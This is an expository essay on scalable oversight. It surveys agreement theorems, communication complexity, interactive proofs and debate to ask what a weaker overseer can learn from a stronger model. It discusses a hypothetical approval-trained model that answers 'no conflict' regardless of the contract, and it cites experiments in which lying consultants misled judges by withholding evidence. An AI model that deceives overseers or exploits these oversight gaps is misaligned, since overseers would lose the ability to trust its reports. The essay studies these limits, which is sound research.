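# Limits on how much a weaker overseer can learn through dialogue with a stronger model

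## The setting: a weaker questioner and a stronger answerer

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system whose work the supervisor cannot fully evaluate. One approach is dialogue, in which a weaker party, the overseer, questions a stronger one, the respondent, and decides from the replies what to believe or accept. The overseer may be a person or a smaller AI model, and the respondent is usually a large model. Economists, logicians and computer scientists have proved a good deal about such exchanges, much of it decades before capable language models existed.

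A company might have a model draft a supply contract of 400 clauses. The company's lawyer must approve the contract and has one afternoon to find out whether any two clauses contradict each other. She asks the model, and it answers that none do. She then has to decide whether to believe the answer and whether more questions would help.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives a similar example, in which having a person carefully read a long legal contract to produce one training label would cost far too much. Software teams already face this problem. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders that was paid for by a company that sells AI code review. Of the respondents, 47 percent said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote, and only 26 percent were very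 confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

### Three gaps

The model may have more information than the lawyer, be able to compute more, and have different aims. Each of these limits her questioning in its own way, though people often group them under the word "stronger".

Suppose first that only the model has read the contract, that the lawyer reasons as well as it does, and that it answers honestly. One reply then settles the question she asked, but not the questions she didn't think of, such as whether a penalty clause that contradicts nothing would still ruin the company. The fault may also depend on something only she knows, such as a promise she made to another customer by telephone. Neither party can find that fault until one has told the other enough. Communication complexity is the study of how much is enough, measured as the fewest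 bits two parties must exchange to compute something that depends on the information each holds.

If both parties now have the full text, the lawyer in one sense has nothing left to learn, because she has all the information she needs. But checking all 79,800 pairs of the 400 clauses would take her 1,330 hours at a minute per pair. If larger groups of clauses can also be contradictory even when no two of them conflict, there are about 2^400 groups to consider, too many for any computer to check one by one. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, compares gaps of this size to the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

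An honest respondent helps with the computation gap more for some answers than for others. If the model answers that clauses 31 and 207 conflict, she can check by reading those two clauses. But no single pair can show her that nothing conflicts, so if the model gives that answer, she must either trust it or spend 1,330 hours checking every pair.

To illustrate the gap in aims, suppose training rewarded the model for drafts that lawyers approved, and it now answers "no conflict" whatever the contract contains. Since the answer would be the same in every case, it gives the lawyer no information about whether the clauses conflict, and she should not change her opinion. This gap alone is fairly harmless, because a lawyer who had read the contract and could compare the clauses herself would not need to ask.

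A stronger answerer can mislead a questioner by withholding evidence that the questioner cannot see. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) ran consultancies, in which a judge hears from a single model that argues for one assigned answer. The questions were about a story that the model could read and the human judges could not. The judges chose wrongly in 22 percent of the consultancies, and in 74 percent of those failures they had been unable to get the key evidence from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. A judge who saw no contrary evidence could not tell whether none existed or the consultant was hiding it. Human consultants can also mislead judges. In Michael and colleagues' *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), dishonest human consultants deceived judges 40 percent of the time.

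Experimenters can partly separate the gap in information from the gap in ability. Khan and colleagues distinguish two set-ups. In one, every participant is the same model but the judge cannot see the text. In the other, a stronger model argues before a weaker one. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used the second kind in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Claude Opus 4.5 argued, non-experts and less capable language models judged, and nobody had a private text. They chose the models by benchmark scores, which they concede are a limited measure of the gap in ability. That gap also includes abilities, such as persuasion, that need not help the judge. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) reports no obvious way to adjust for how much "information" or "intelligence" a protocol delivers to the judge. A judge who does better after a conversation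 may have picked up facts or borrowed some reasoning, and the score alone does not show which.

### The basic terms

A smaller version of the case is enough to define the terms. Suppose the contract has two halves and at most one fault. The model is honest and has read only the first half, and the lawyer has read neither half.

A *state of the world* is one way things could be, complete in every respect that matters to the question. The three states here are no fault, a fault in the first half, and a fault in the second half. A *knowledge partition* divides the states into groups that an agent cannot tell apart. The lawyer's partition is a single group of all three states, while the model can separate "fault in the first half" from the other two. A *prior* is the probability distribution an agent starts from, say 80 percent for no fault and 10 percent for each of the other two states. A *common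 prior* is one that both agents share. A *posterior* is what the prior becomes after evidence. When the model reports that the first half is sound, the lawyer rules out one state, and her probability of no fault rises from 80 percent to 0.8/0.9, or about 89 percent.

She can make that calculation only because she knows which half the model has read. Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* makes the general point that messages between agents are useless if the agents do not know each other's partitions, because neither can work out what a message rules out. The usual solution is to include what each agent knows in the state of the world.

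Partitions also bring in a more questionable assumption. As *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* explains, agents in models of this kind know every logical consequence of what they know. If the lawyer had the full contract, she would immediately know whether it contains a contradiction. Partitions therefore describe the information gap well, but they rule out the computation gap by definition.

A *protocol* is a set of rules for who may send what, in what order, and when the exchange ends. For example, the lawyer names a clause, the model replies whether it conflicts with any other, and they stop after ten questions. The *transcript* is the full record of messages, in this case ten clause numbers with a yes or no after each. Complexity theorists often draw a protocol as a tree, as in *Toward Better Depth Lower Bounds* (2023). Each branch is a message, a transcript is a path down from the root,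 and the longest path gives the maximum number of bits exchanged. In practice the stopping rule matters a good deal. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the human reviewer a fixed budget of rounds and makes rejection the default when the budget runs out.

Two agents *agree within ε with probability 1−δ* when the probability that their estimates differ by more than ε is at most δ. For example, estimates of 0.89 and 0.86 agree within 0.05.

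An *upper bound* is a proof that some protocol can do a job with at most a stated amount of resources. A *lower bound* is a proof that no protocol of a given kind can do it with less. Suppose the lawyer works alone on the 400 clauses, can only compare two at a time, and must never miss a conflicting pair. Comparing every pair is enough, so 79,800 comparisons is an upper bound. It is also a lower bound, because any pair she skipped might contain the only conflict. Lower bounds are harder to prove because, as Roughgarden (2015) stresses in *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)*, they must cover every method, including clever ones nobody has thought of. This also makes them useful, since someone who knows that no efficient method exists can stop looking for one and ask for a weaker guarantee. But a lower bound applies only to the kind of protocol it was proved for. If the lawyer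 can get one reply from a respondent she knows to be honest and well informed, she needs a single bit instead of 79,800 comparisons.

### Order notation

Theorists usually report how the amount of work grows with the size of the problem, written n, rather than its exact amount. A quantity is O(n²) if there are constants a and b such that it never exceeds a + b·n². It is Ω(n²) if, once n is large enough, it is always at least some fixed positive multiple of n². The number of pairs among n clauses, n(n−1)/2, is both, because it never exceeds n²/2 and is at least n²/4 from two clauses upward. Doubling the contract to 800 clauses roughly quadruples the comparisons, to 319,600. The notation ignores constant factors, so the total time is O(n²) whether each comparison takes a minute or a day, though the difference matters to a lawyer with one afternoon.

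Much slower growth is possible. Naming one pair out of 79,800 takes 17 bits, and naming one out of 319,600 takes 19. A quantity that rises by a fixed amount each time the problem doubles in size is of order log n. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives bounds of this order on the number of bits a verifier must read to settle a debate between two models. O(log n) bits are enough for a very broad class of problems, and any yes-or-no question whose answer depends on all n bits of the input needs Ω(log n).

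When theorists call an agent's computation *bounded*, they normally mean that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n. They treat exponential running times, such as 2^n, as infeasible. In a 2011 essay, Aaronson concedes that a running time of n^10000 is "efficient" only in theory, but he defends the convention because it has matched practice remarkably often.

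### Four things an overseer may want

An overseer might have at least four aims. It is easy to prove a result about one of them and then talk as though it applied to another.

The questioner may want to reach agreement with the respondent. In the two-halves example, one message is enough, because afterwards the lawyer and the model both put the chance of a sound contract at 0.89. If the fault is in the second half, they agree but are both confidently wrong. Aumann's theorem, that honest Bayesian reasoners with a common prior cannot knowingly disagree, is about this kind of agreement. Aaronson writes in his own analysis, "Whether the agents' expectations agree with external reality is irrelevant." He notes that two agents who ignored all their evidence and both answered 1/2 would agree before exchanging any messages.

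More often she wants the right answer, so that she signs the contract if it is sound and refuses if it is not. She can get it without understanding anything, by believing a respondent that happens to be honest and correct. Most of communication complexity is about getting the right answer.

A careful lawyer will want to check the answer on grounds that would hold up even if the model were lying. Interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier tests the claims of a powerful and untrusted prover, address this problem. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an organiser reviewing a conference schedule that a model claims is free of clashes. The organiser asks whether a speaker named Lee can attend two sessions, and the model must point to the relevant entries. They show a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, so the organiser can see the clash without knowing how the model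 built the schedule. In this scheme, replies that only clarify don't count as evidence, even if they feel helpful.

Lastly, she may want to learn the knowledge behind the answer so that she can deal with the next contract herself. Checking the answer does not by itself give her that knowledge. For example, *zero-knowledge* proofs convince the verifier that a claim is true and reveal nothing else. Formal inquiry dialogues, in which two agents pool facts and rules to build an argument, come closer to conveying the reasons, but a weaker party may not be able to understand them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) warn in *AI safety via debate* that sophisticated arguments will rest on concepts the judge cannot understand. Carro and colleagues tested something close to this kind of learning by asking human judges, after a debate, about a related point that the debaters had not argued. Accuracy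 rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, but the increase was not statistically significant.

### What the families of results assume

The theorems differ at least as much in their assumptions as in their aims. The classical agreement results need honest agents, a common prior and the ability to compute any expectation exactly, though Aaronson also treats agents with limited computing power. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, drops the common prior, reasonably arguing that nobody can expect an AI to share one with every person it works with. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) makes no assumptions about probability distributions and requires feasible computations. When the respondent may lie, theorists drop the prior and rely on tests or on a second respondent with a reason to object. Chen and colleagues point out that debate, which uses a second respondent, needs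 two models of equal ability, one of which is truthful.

| Family of results | Answers | Shared prior | Computation | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement theorems | Honest | Yes | Unbounded; some bounded versions | Agreement |
| Agreement without a common prior | Honest | No | Unbounded and bounded versions | Agreement |
| Communication complexity | Honest | Not needed | Unbounded; only the bits exchanged count | Right answer |
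| Inquiry dialogues | Honest | None; agents hold facts and rules | Usually not counted | Reasons behind an answer |
| Strategic communication | Self-interested | Usually yes | Unbounded | Right answer, as far as aims overlap |
| Interactive proofs | Untrusted | Not needed | Bounded verifier; prover bounded or unbounded | Checking |
| Debate | Two untrusted respondents, opposed | Not needed | Bounded verifier; provers bounded or unbounded | Right answer, through checking |

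The usefulness of a result marked "unbounded" in the fourth column depends on whether it is a lower or an upper bound. A lower bound on the number of messages needed by honest agents with unlimited reasoning power also applies to a human lawyer and a real model, since they can't manage with fewer. Nayebi relies on this when he treats his framework as a best case and concludes that anything inefficient there should be avoided in practice. An upper bound for the same ideal agents gives much less assurance about real ones, which may need more messages.

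When the respondent is untrusted, it is safer to assume that it has unlimited computing power, because the guarantee then covers a liar of any ability. Chen and colleagues call this statistical soundness, and they call a guarantee that holds only against liars with bounded computation computational soundness. A lawyer who does not know how capable her model is has reason to prefer statistical soundness. However, in their protocols for computations that consult human judgement in several dependent stages, statistical soundness requires more rounds of exchange as the computation gets deeper, while computational soundness requires only a constant number.

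## How exchanging estimates brings honest agents to agree

Suppose an honest lawyer puts the chance that a contract is sound at 60 percent and an honest model puts it at 90. They can't share everything they know, but each can tell the other their estimate, revise it, and report the new one. Under the strong premises of the agreement theorems, their estimates must come to agree, and sooner than one might expect.

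### Aumann's theorem

Robert Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) illustrates the idea with a coin of unknown bias. Two people start from the same prior, under which every bias is equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. When they exchange these estimates, each can work out how the other's toss landed, and both move to 1/2.

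Agreeing is harder if neither person knows how many times the other has tossed the coin. Someone who saw three heads and one tail would also say 2/3, so the listener can't tell how much evidence the estimate is based on. The two may have to announce and revise their estimates more than once. Aumann's theorem limits where this process can stop. If two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal.

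An event is *common knowledge* if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. Partitions give an equivalent definition that is easier to use. We start from the true state and add every state that at least one person cannot tell apart from it. We then do the same for each added state until there are no new states to add. An event is common knowledge if it holds in every state of the resulting block.

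Aumann notes that when two people tell each other their posteriors, the posteriors become common knowledge only if the two trust each other to be honest. They must also know each other's partitions, as in any model of this kind.

To prove this, let P be the block, A the event, and q₁ and q₂ the two posteriors. The block consists of whole groups from the first person's partition, P₁, P₂ and so on. Since it is common knowledge that her posterior is q₁, it equals q₁ in each group, so p(A ∩ Pⱼ) = q₁·p(Pⱼ). Adding these up gives p(A ∩ P) = q₁·p(P). The block also consists of whole groups from the second person's partition, so by the same reasoning p(A ∩ P) = q₂·p(P), and therefore q₁ = q₂.

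Two people can know each other's posteriors and still disagree. Aumann gives an example with four equally likely states, a, b, c and d. The first person can tell only whether the state is in {a, b} or {c, d}, and the second can tell only whether it is d. The event is {a, d} and the true state is a. The first person's posterior is 1/2 and the second's is 1/3, and each knows the other's posterior. They still differ because the second person thinks the state might be c, and in c the first person would not know whether the second's posterior was 1/3 or 1.

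The second person now says "1/3" aloud. The first person already knew this estimate, but the announcement publicly rules out d. If the state were c, the first person would now say 0. She says "1/2" instead, which rules out c, so the second person's estimate also becomes 1/2.

Real conversations rarely produce perfect common knowledge. Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, prove that a version of the theorem holds without it. If the posteriors are nearly common knowledge, in a sense the paper defines precisely, the most they can differ depends only on how close they are to being common knowledge. The results also cover exchanges over a noisy channel.

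### A conversation on nine states

Aumann's theorem describes the agreement at the end of a conversation. In 1982 the economists John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis proved that the conversation reaches this agreement if there are finitely many states. After each announcement, the listener drops every state in which the speaker would have announced a different number. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) restates this updating rule.

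Alice and Bob consider nine equally likely states, numbered 1 to 9. Alice's partition is {1,2,3}, {4,5,6}, {7,8,9}, and Bob's is {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8}, {9}. Both estimate the probability of the event {3,4}, and the true state is 1. At the start, the groups in the two partitions overlap in a chain from 1 to 9, so neither estimate is common knowledge.

| Turn | Speaker | Estimate | Newly ruled out | Still possible to an eavesdropper |
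|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | 1/3 | 7, 8, 9 | 1 to 6 |
| 2 | Bob | 1/2 | 5, 6 | 1 to 4 |
| 3 | Alice | 1/3 | 4 | 1 to 3 |
| 4 | Bob | 1/3 | none | 1 to 3 |

Alice knows that the state is 1, 2 or 3, and one of those is in the event, so she says 1/3. She would also have said 1/3 in states 4, 5 and 6, but 0 in states 7, 8 and 9. Bob already knew that the state was 1, 2, 3 or 4, and two of those are in the event, so he says 1/2. He would have said 0 in states 5 and 6.

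Alice learns nothing about the state from Bob's answer, so she repeats her estimate of 1/3. If the state had been 4, she would have started with {4,5,6}, ruled out 5 and 6 after Bob's answer, and given an estimate of 1. Her repetition therefore rules out 4 for Bob, who is left with 1, 2 and 3 and lowers his estimate to 1/3. The event is in fact false in state 1, but neither of them can tell.

So an agent can convey new information by repeating the same estimate, and this can continue for as long as the two disagree. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis had shown that two rational agents can repeat the same pair of conflicting opinions for any number of rounds and then suddenly agree. In 2023 they showed that any finite sequence of estimates, however erratic, could open a rational exchange, provided that whenever one party claims certainty, the other agrees at once. In one of their examples, the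 parties state 1/4 four times in total and then both move to 3/4. In another, an expert says 3/4 throughout, while the listener answers 1/4 twice before agreeing. An auditor who has only the numbers from one conversation therefore can't tell whether two honest reasoners produced them.

### How many messages agreement takes

A conversation that is guaranteed to end could still take far too long. Aaronson (2004), in *How Long Until We Get Along?*, proved that two people don't need to exchange nearly everything they know to reach agreement. He had expected that they would need to, which would have explained why honest and rational friends disagree.

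In Aaronson's setting, Alice and Bob take turns announcing their estimates of some quantity between 0 and 1, such as a probability. After at most 1/(δε²) messages, they agree within ε with probability 1−δ. This limit doesn't depend on how much either of them knows, so it is the same whether a model has read ten contracts or a million.

For ε = δ = 0.1, the bound is 1/(0.1 × 0.01), or 1,000 messages. At 30 seconds a message, that is more than eight hours, so the lawyer with one afternoon would run out of time in the worst case. Greater precision raises the bound sharply. With ε = 0.01 and the same δ, it is 100,000 messages.

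The proof tracks the square of the latest speaker's estimate, averaged over all possible states according to the prior. Since estimates lie between 0 and 1, this average can't exceed 1.

Now suppose Alice announces her estimate and Bob updates. Across all the states in which Alice would have announced that number, Bob's new estimates average out to it, because both are averages of the same quantity over the same states. But Bob's estimates may be spread out around that number, and spreading numbers out around a fixed average raises the average of their squares. The rise equals the average squared gap between Alice's estimate and Bob's new one:

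average of (Bob's new estimate)² = average of (Alice's estimate)² + average of (the gap)²

If the gap is larger than ε with probability at least δ, the average square rises by more than δε². Since the average square stays between 0 and 1, it can rise this much at most 1/(δε²) times. In the nine-state example, it is 2/27 for Alice's first estimate, 3/27 for Bob's reply and 4/27 for Alice's second estimate. It then stops rising because the two agree in every state.

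Exact estimates are real numbers, and writing one out might take any number of digits. Aaronson shows that two bits per message are enough. His protocol uses an imaginary eavesdropper, Charlie, who shares the prior and hears every message but has no private information, so Alice and Bob can both compute his estimate. On her turn, Alice says "high" if her estimate is more than ε/4 above Charlie's, "low" if it is more than ε/4 below, and "medium" otherwise. Bob does the same. The number of messages is still of order 1/(δε²), but the constant in the proof, which Aaronson did not try to make small, is 3,072. For ε = δ = 0.1, that gives about three million messages.

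Whether two estimates count as close depends on how we measure the distance between them. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) gives the example of two experts who put the chance of a catastrophe at one in ten billion and one in a hundred. The absolute difference is small, but anyone deciding whether to take precautions would consider it a serious disagreement. The paper adapts Aaronson's protocol to a broad family of other measures, including one that treats these estimates as far apart, and the number of bits exchanged still does not depend on how much the experts know.

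### Limits of the guarantee

The probability 1−δ is a probability under the shared prior. As Aaronson puts it, Alice and Bob enter the conversation expecting that they will probably agree. If the prior is badly wrong about the world, the true state may be among those given negligible probability, and then the bound guarantees nothing. Even with a correct prior, the two-bit protocol can, in particular states, take a number of steps proportional to the amount of information the agents have. Exact agreement may require each agent to send everything it knows.

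Agents who have reached agreement can also disagree again after another message. In *The Communication Cost of Agreement*, Aaronson (2004) describes an exchange in which Alice says she now agrees with Bob and wants to stop, and Bob replies that, because she wants to stop, he no longer agrees. Aaronson's solution is to fix the length of the conversation in advance by picking a number of messages at random between 1 and 1/(δε²). The chance that they disagree by more than ε when the conversation ends is then at most δ.

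This is a weakness for an overseer who needs a decision that will stand. In *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026) define *lasting agreement* as the point after which the parties' agreed action never changes. They construct problems in which each party has n possible observations and lasting agreement takes on the order of n rounds. Reporting an observation takes only about log n bits, so in those problems the parties would need far less communication if they reported their observations instead of trading recommendations.

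### How few messages might be enough

Many conversations will be shorter than the upper bound of 1/(δε²). In his talk on the subject, Aaronson says that about log(1/ε) steps usually suffice for ordinary functions. He had to design a function specifically to make the standard protocol slow.

In this construction, each message creates a new disagreement. Alice holds hidden values x₁, x₂, … and Bob holds y₁, y₂, …, each either +1 or −1. They are estimating a quantity equal to 1/2 plus a sum of small terms, each of which depends on one of Alice's values and one of Bob's. When Alice's estimate reveals x₁, Bob can evaluate the term x₁y₁, which moves his estimate 2ε away from hers. His reply reveals y₁, so Alice can evaluate y₁x₂, which moves her estimate 2ε away from his. They stay 2ε apart until they have used all the hidden values. Aaronson shows that, with δ fixed at 1/2, the standard protocol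 needs at least on the order of 1/(ε² log(1/ε)) messages, so his upper bound for that protocol is nearly the best possible.

Another protocol solves the same problem in two messages. Alice sends her first few values and Bob sends his, but each replaces some of them with coin flips, more often further down the list. The last values are almost pure noise, so stopping there doesn't create a new disagreement. The natural approach of announcing one's current best estimate can therefore take more communication than necessary.

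The paper's only lower bound that applies to every protocol is of order log(1/ε) bits. It comes from an easy case in which Alice and Bob each hold a random number and want the average. To get within ε, each needs the leading digits of the other's number. With ε = 0.1, the lower bound is about three bits, ignoring constants, while the upper bound is in the thousands. These theorems don't establish where the number of bits required falls between the two bounds.

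Few people have tried to close the gap. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) calls Aaronson's paper the stand-out in an area with little other work. In 2025 Nayebi extended the lower bound to many agents and many tasks, but his bound is still only log(1/ε) for each pair of agents on each task. Progress on the upper bound has come from changing what the parties exchange. In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, two Bayesians with a shared prior tell each other only which action they would recommend, and they stop when each regards the other's choice as within ε of the best. That takes order 1/(εδ) messages, or about 100 when ε and δ are both 0.1. A doctor and a diagnostic model may therefore agree on a treatment sooner than they would agree on a probability.

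### How far a listener should move

Aaronson credits the economist Robin Hanson with an observation that shows how differently these agents behave from ordinary people. Bob says there is a 5 percent chance that anyone will build useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice then says 90 percent. If they are honest Bayesians with a common prior, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90 percent on average, whereas in ordinary life she might hope to move him to 10 or 15. He may land on 85 or 95, depending on what else he knows, but the deviations cancel out because Alice's 90 already takes account of Bob's 5 and of whatever evidence might lie behind it.

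The average has to cover every state in which the two would have made the same announcements. Aaronson also states the result for Alice's private expectation, but the nine-state example shows that this is too strong. Alice knows that the state is 1, 2 or 3, so she is certain that Bob will answer her first 1/3 with 1/2. But across the six states in which she would have said 1/3, he answers 1/2 in four and 0 in two, so his average answer is 1/3. The message bound requires only the public version of the result.

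The public version can at least be tested. One conversation in which Bob keeps his estimate isn't enough, because rational agents can hold different estimates for a long time. The test requires many conversations in which the overseer said 5 percent and the respondent then said 90. If the premises held and the shared prior matched the world, the overseers' next estimates would average about 90. If they averaged 15, at least one premise would be false.

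Human arguments don't usually work this way. Aaronson observes that people who discuss a contested topic usually come away more convinced of what they already believed, and that opponents rarely expect to convince or be convinced. Some of that stubbornness is sensible in an overseer. Fully adopting the other party's estimate is right only when that party is honest and calculates well. A lawyer who did this with a model trained to win her approval would approve whatever it proposed.

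### The dispute over the common prior

A lack of time to talk doesn't explain why people disagree, so the explanation may lie in one of the other premises. Most of the debate has been about the common prior.

Aumann took the case for assuming a common prior from the game theorist John Harsanyi, who held that two people who had always received exactly the same information would have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann admitted that his own theorem might count against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions still disagree strongly. He did not think this evidence was conclusive, because such people may still suspect each other of systematic biases in reasoning.

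The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson read the theory more harshly, as implying that honest disagreement is impossible. In a passage of "Are Disagreements Honest?" that Econlib (2015) quotes, they argue that another person's opinion is such a powerful summary of what that person knows that hearing it should remove any disagreement due to differences in information.

Aaronson sets out a reply to the objection that people have different priors. It holds that something made the priors differ, perhaps a teacher or a circle of friends, and that before this influence the two people had the same prior. What they have now are therefore only different posteriors. Traced back far enough, the argument leaves genes as the last possible source of difference, which raises the question of how much confidence anyone should place in an opinion, knowing that with other genes they would hold the opposite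 one. Hanson makes a related argument from a "pre-prior", a probability distribution over the priors a person might have ended up with. Under the pre-prior, Alice has no reason to favour her own prior over Bob's.

Aaronson rejects this and calls the common prior assumption "fundamentally misguided" as a way to understand disagreement. He objects that nothing seems to determine what the common prior would be. Shared human genes can't determine it, because the same argument would oblige people to share a prior with extraterrestrials. A mathematical rule that favours simple hypotheses can't either, because the probabilities it gives to roughly equally simple hypotheses depend on an arbitrary choice of programming language. He also objects that working out what one would believe under someone else's prior is very different from adopting that prior. He does not conclude that all priors are equally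 rational, but he offers no rule for identifying the rational ones.

Aaronson describes people more accurately, but Cowen and Hanson's argument still has some force as advice, since it is awkward to hold a view firmly while knowing that an accident of birth produced it. A person and an AI model would find it even harder to reason back to a shared starting point, because they have no common childhood and the model's starting point depends on training data and methods that its developers chose. The same awkwardness applies to the model's estimates. A model trained on other data might have estimated 40 percent instead of 90, and a lawyer who is given the 90 can't tell from the number how much of it reflects evidence about her contract.

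## Why agreement does not guarantee an accurate answer

Alice and Bob each toss a fair coin in private, and someone asks them for the probability that the results differ. Alice has heads, but Bob's coin is equally likely to show heads or tails, so she says 1/2. Bob reasons the same way and also says 1/2. They agree exactly after one message each, but neither has learned anything, because each would have said 1/2 whatever their own coin showed. They could repeat the number forever without learning more. If Alice had said "heads" instead, Bob would have known the answer from that single bit. Computer scientists call the function in this example *exclusive-or*, because it is true when exactly one of the two coins shows heads.

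The lawyer and the model can end up in the same position. Suppose she promised a customer delivery in a specific month, either March or April, and the model doesn't know which. The contract, which only the model has read, also names one of those months. Since neither knows the other's month, both put the probability that the contract breaks her promise at 50 percent. Their agreement doesn't help her find out whether it does, even though the premises of the agreement theorems all hold, and so does Aaronson's limit on the number of messages.

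In this literature, an estimate is *accurate* if it is close to what the parties would believe after pooling everything they know. The nine-state conversation ended with an accurate estimate of 1/3. Alice's {1,2,3} and Bob's {1,2,3,4} share three states, so pooling would also have given 1/3. In the coin example, the pooled estimate is 0 or 1, and both parties are off by 1/2.

### Substitutes and complements

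Two pieces of information are *substitutes* if each is worth less to someone who already has the other, and *complements* if each is worth more. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) bases these definitions on the marginal value of information in a decision. Two copies of the same report are substitutes because the second adds nothing. The two coins are complements because either one alone is useless, but together they settle the answer.

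To make this exact, let err(X) be the average squared error of the best estimate someone can make from information X. Alice's signal A and Bob's signal B are substitutes if

err(B) − err(A and B) ≤ err(nothing) − err(A)

The left side is the value of Alice's signal to someone who already has Bob's signal, and the right side is its value to someone who has neither signal. For the coins, the left side is 1/4 and the right side is 0, so the condition fails badly.

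Frongillo and colleagues need a stronger version, which they call *rectangle substitutes*. Messages narrow down which signals each party might have, and signals that began as substitutes could become complements partway through a conversation. The inequality must therefore hold for every pairing of a set of signals Alice might still have with a set Bob might still have.

Under this condition, agreement implies accuracy. If the average squared gap between the two parties' estimates, divided by four, is at most ε, then the average squared distance from each party's estimate to the pooled estimate is at most 10ε^(1/3), whatever protocol they used to reach agreement.

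The proof divides the range from 0 to 1 into short intervals. If the two estimates are usually close, they usually fall in the same interval, so Bob would learn little from hearing which interval Alice's estimate is in. An outsider who knew that interval would gain little from the rest of Alice's signal, because her estimate can vary only slightly within it. The substitutes condition implies that the rest of her signal helps Bob no more than it helps the outsider. Bob therefore has little to learn from Alice, so his estimate must already be close to the pooled one.

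Because of the cube root, the guarantee requires the two estimates to be much closer together than the target error. For a typical error of 0.1, meaning an average squared error of 0.01, ε has to be one billionth, so the estimates must typically lie within about 0.00006 of each other. The bound on communication under Aaronson's two-bit protocol grows with the cube of one over the target squared error, but Frongillo and colleagues show that a different protocol needs only a logarithmic number of bits under the same condition.

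If the inequality fails by at most δ on average, the theorem's error bound rises by only δ. The theorem also implies that parties who reach agreement stay fairly close to it afterwards.

### Which pairs meet the condition

The condition holds automatically when the respondent already knows everything the overseer knows. The overseer's signal then adds nothing to the respondent's, so the left side of the inequality is zero. This happens when a lawyer has skimmed a contract that the model has read in full, provided nothing outside the contract matters. Bedaywi and colleagues point to a related theorem for signals that are independent given the true state, such as two medical tests whose errors are unrelated.

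The condition fails when the answer depends on how two private facts fit together. The promised delivery month is one example. Another is whether the two halves of a contract contradict each other, when the lawyer has read one half and the model has read the other.

Making agreement safe can conflict with the reason for consulting a model. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that overlap between a person's information and an AI's reduces what the AI adds, even if she makes the best possible use of its signal. If both have the same information, agreement is perfectly safe, but the consultation is pointless. The overseer gets both safety and a large benefit only if the model has all the information she has and a good deal more.

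### The weak-learning condition

Real parties rarely know the exact prior that the substitutes theorem requires. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) drops this requirement but aims for less accuracy. Two parties, such as a clinician and a model, face a new case every day. The clinician might notice a patient's mood or smell, which is hard to encode for the model, while the model has learned from more data than she could ever use. They take turns predicting the outcome for a fixed number of rounds, without sharing what they observed, and then find out what happened.

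The goal is to predict as well over many days as the best predictor in a benchmark class, where the predictors use both parties' observations. The main example is the class of linear formulas, which multiply each observation by a weight and add the results.

The *weak-learning condition* requires that if the parties could beat the best constant guess together, at least one could also beat it alone. Suppose that, for any distribution of cases, some predictor in the joint class has an average squared error lower by γ than the best constant guess. Then at least one party must have a predictor, based only on its own observations, that beats the constant guess by some smaller positive amount w(γ). Linear formulas satisfy this condition with w(γ) = γ²/(16C²), where C limits the size of each party's predictions.

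To see why this is enough, consider all the days on which both parties settled on 70 percent. If a joint formula would have done better on those days, then by the weak-learning condition one of the parties could also have done better alone. But the protocol requires each party to do about as well, on every such group of days, as its own best predictor would have done. Neither party could therefore have done much better alone, so the joint formula couldn't have done much better either. Collina and colleagues show how to adapt standard learning algorithms to meet this requirement efficiently.

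Some complements pass this test. Suppose a model has a thermometer reading equal to the true temperature plus an error, and a technician knows only the error. Knowing the error doesn't help her estimate the temperature until she has the reading, so the substitutes condition fails. But in conversation she can work out the reading from the model's estimate, then subtract the error to get the true temperature. Collina and colleagues use a construction of this kind to show that conversation is sometimes necessary, because no way of combining the two parties' separate best predictions matches the joint formula.

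The coin example shows how weak the guarantee can be. No linear formula in the two results beats a constant guess of 1/2, so the parties match the best linear formula by agreeing on 1/2. A richer benchmark class that contained exclusive-or would violate the weak-learning condition, since neither party alone can beat the constant guess. Collina and colleagues prove more generally that whenever the condition fails, there are cases in which neither party can improve alone but a joint predictor could.

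The result also holds for two Bayesians who share a correct prior, whatever that prior is. After K rounds, their average squared error exceeds that of the best linear formula by at most order K^(−1/6). Halving that bound takes 64 times as many rounds.

### How bad an agreed decision can be

Overseers often need a decision more than a probability. In August 2026, Bedaywi and colleagues studied parties who share goals and tell each other which action they would recommend.

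One of their constructions extends the coin example to larger numbers. Alice and Bob each hold a random number from 0 to 1,023, and the task is to name the remainder when the sum is divided by 1,024. A correct answer scores almost 1, or slightly more if the correct answer is 0, and a wrong answer scores nothing. Every remainder looks equally likely to both of them, so both recommend 0 for its slightly higher score. They agree at once, never have a reason to change, and are right one time in 1,024. Someone who heard both numbers, which take 10 bits each, would always be right.

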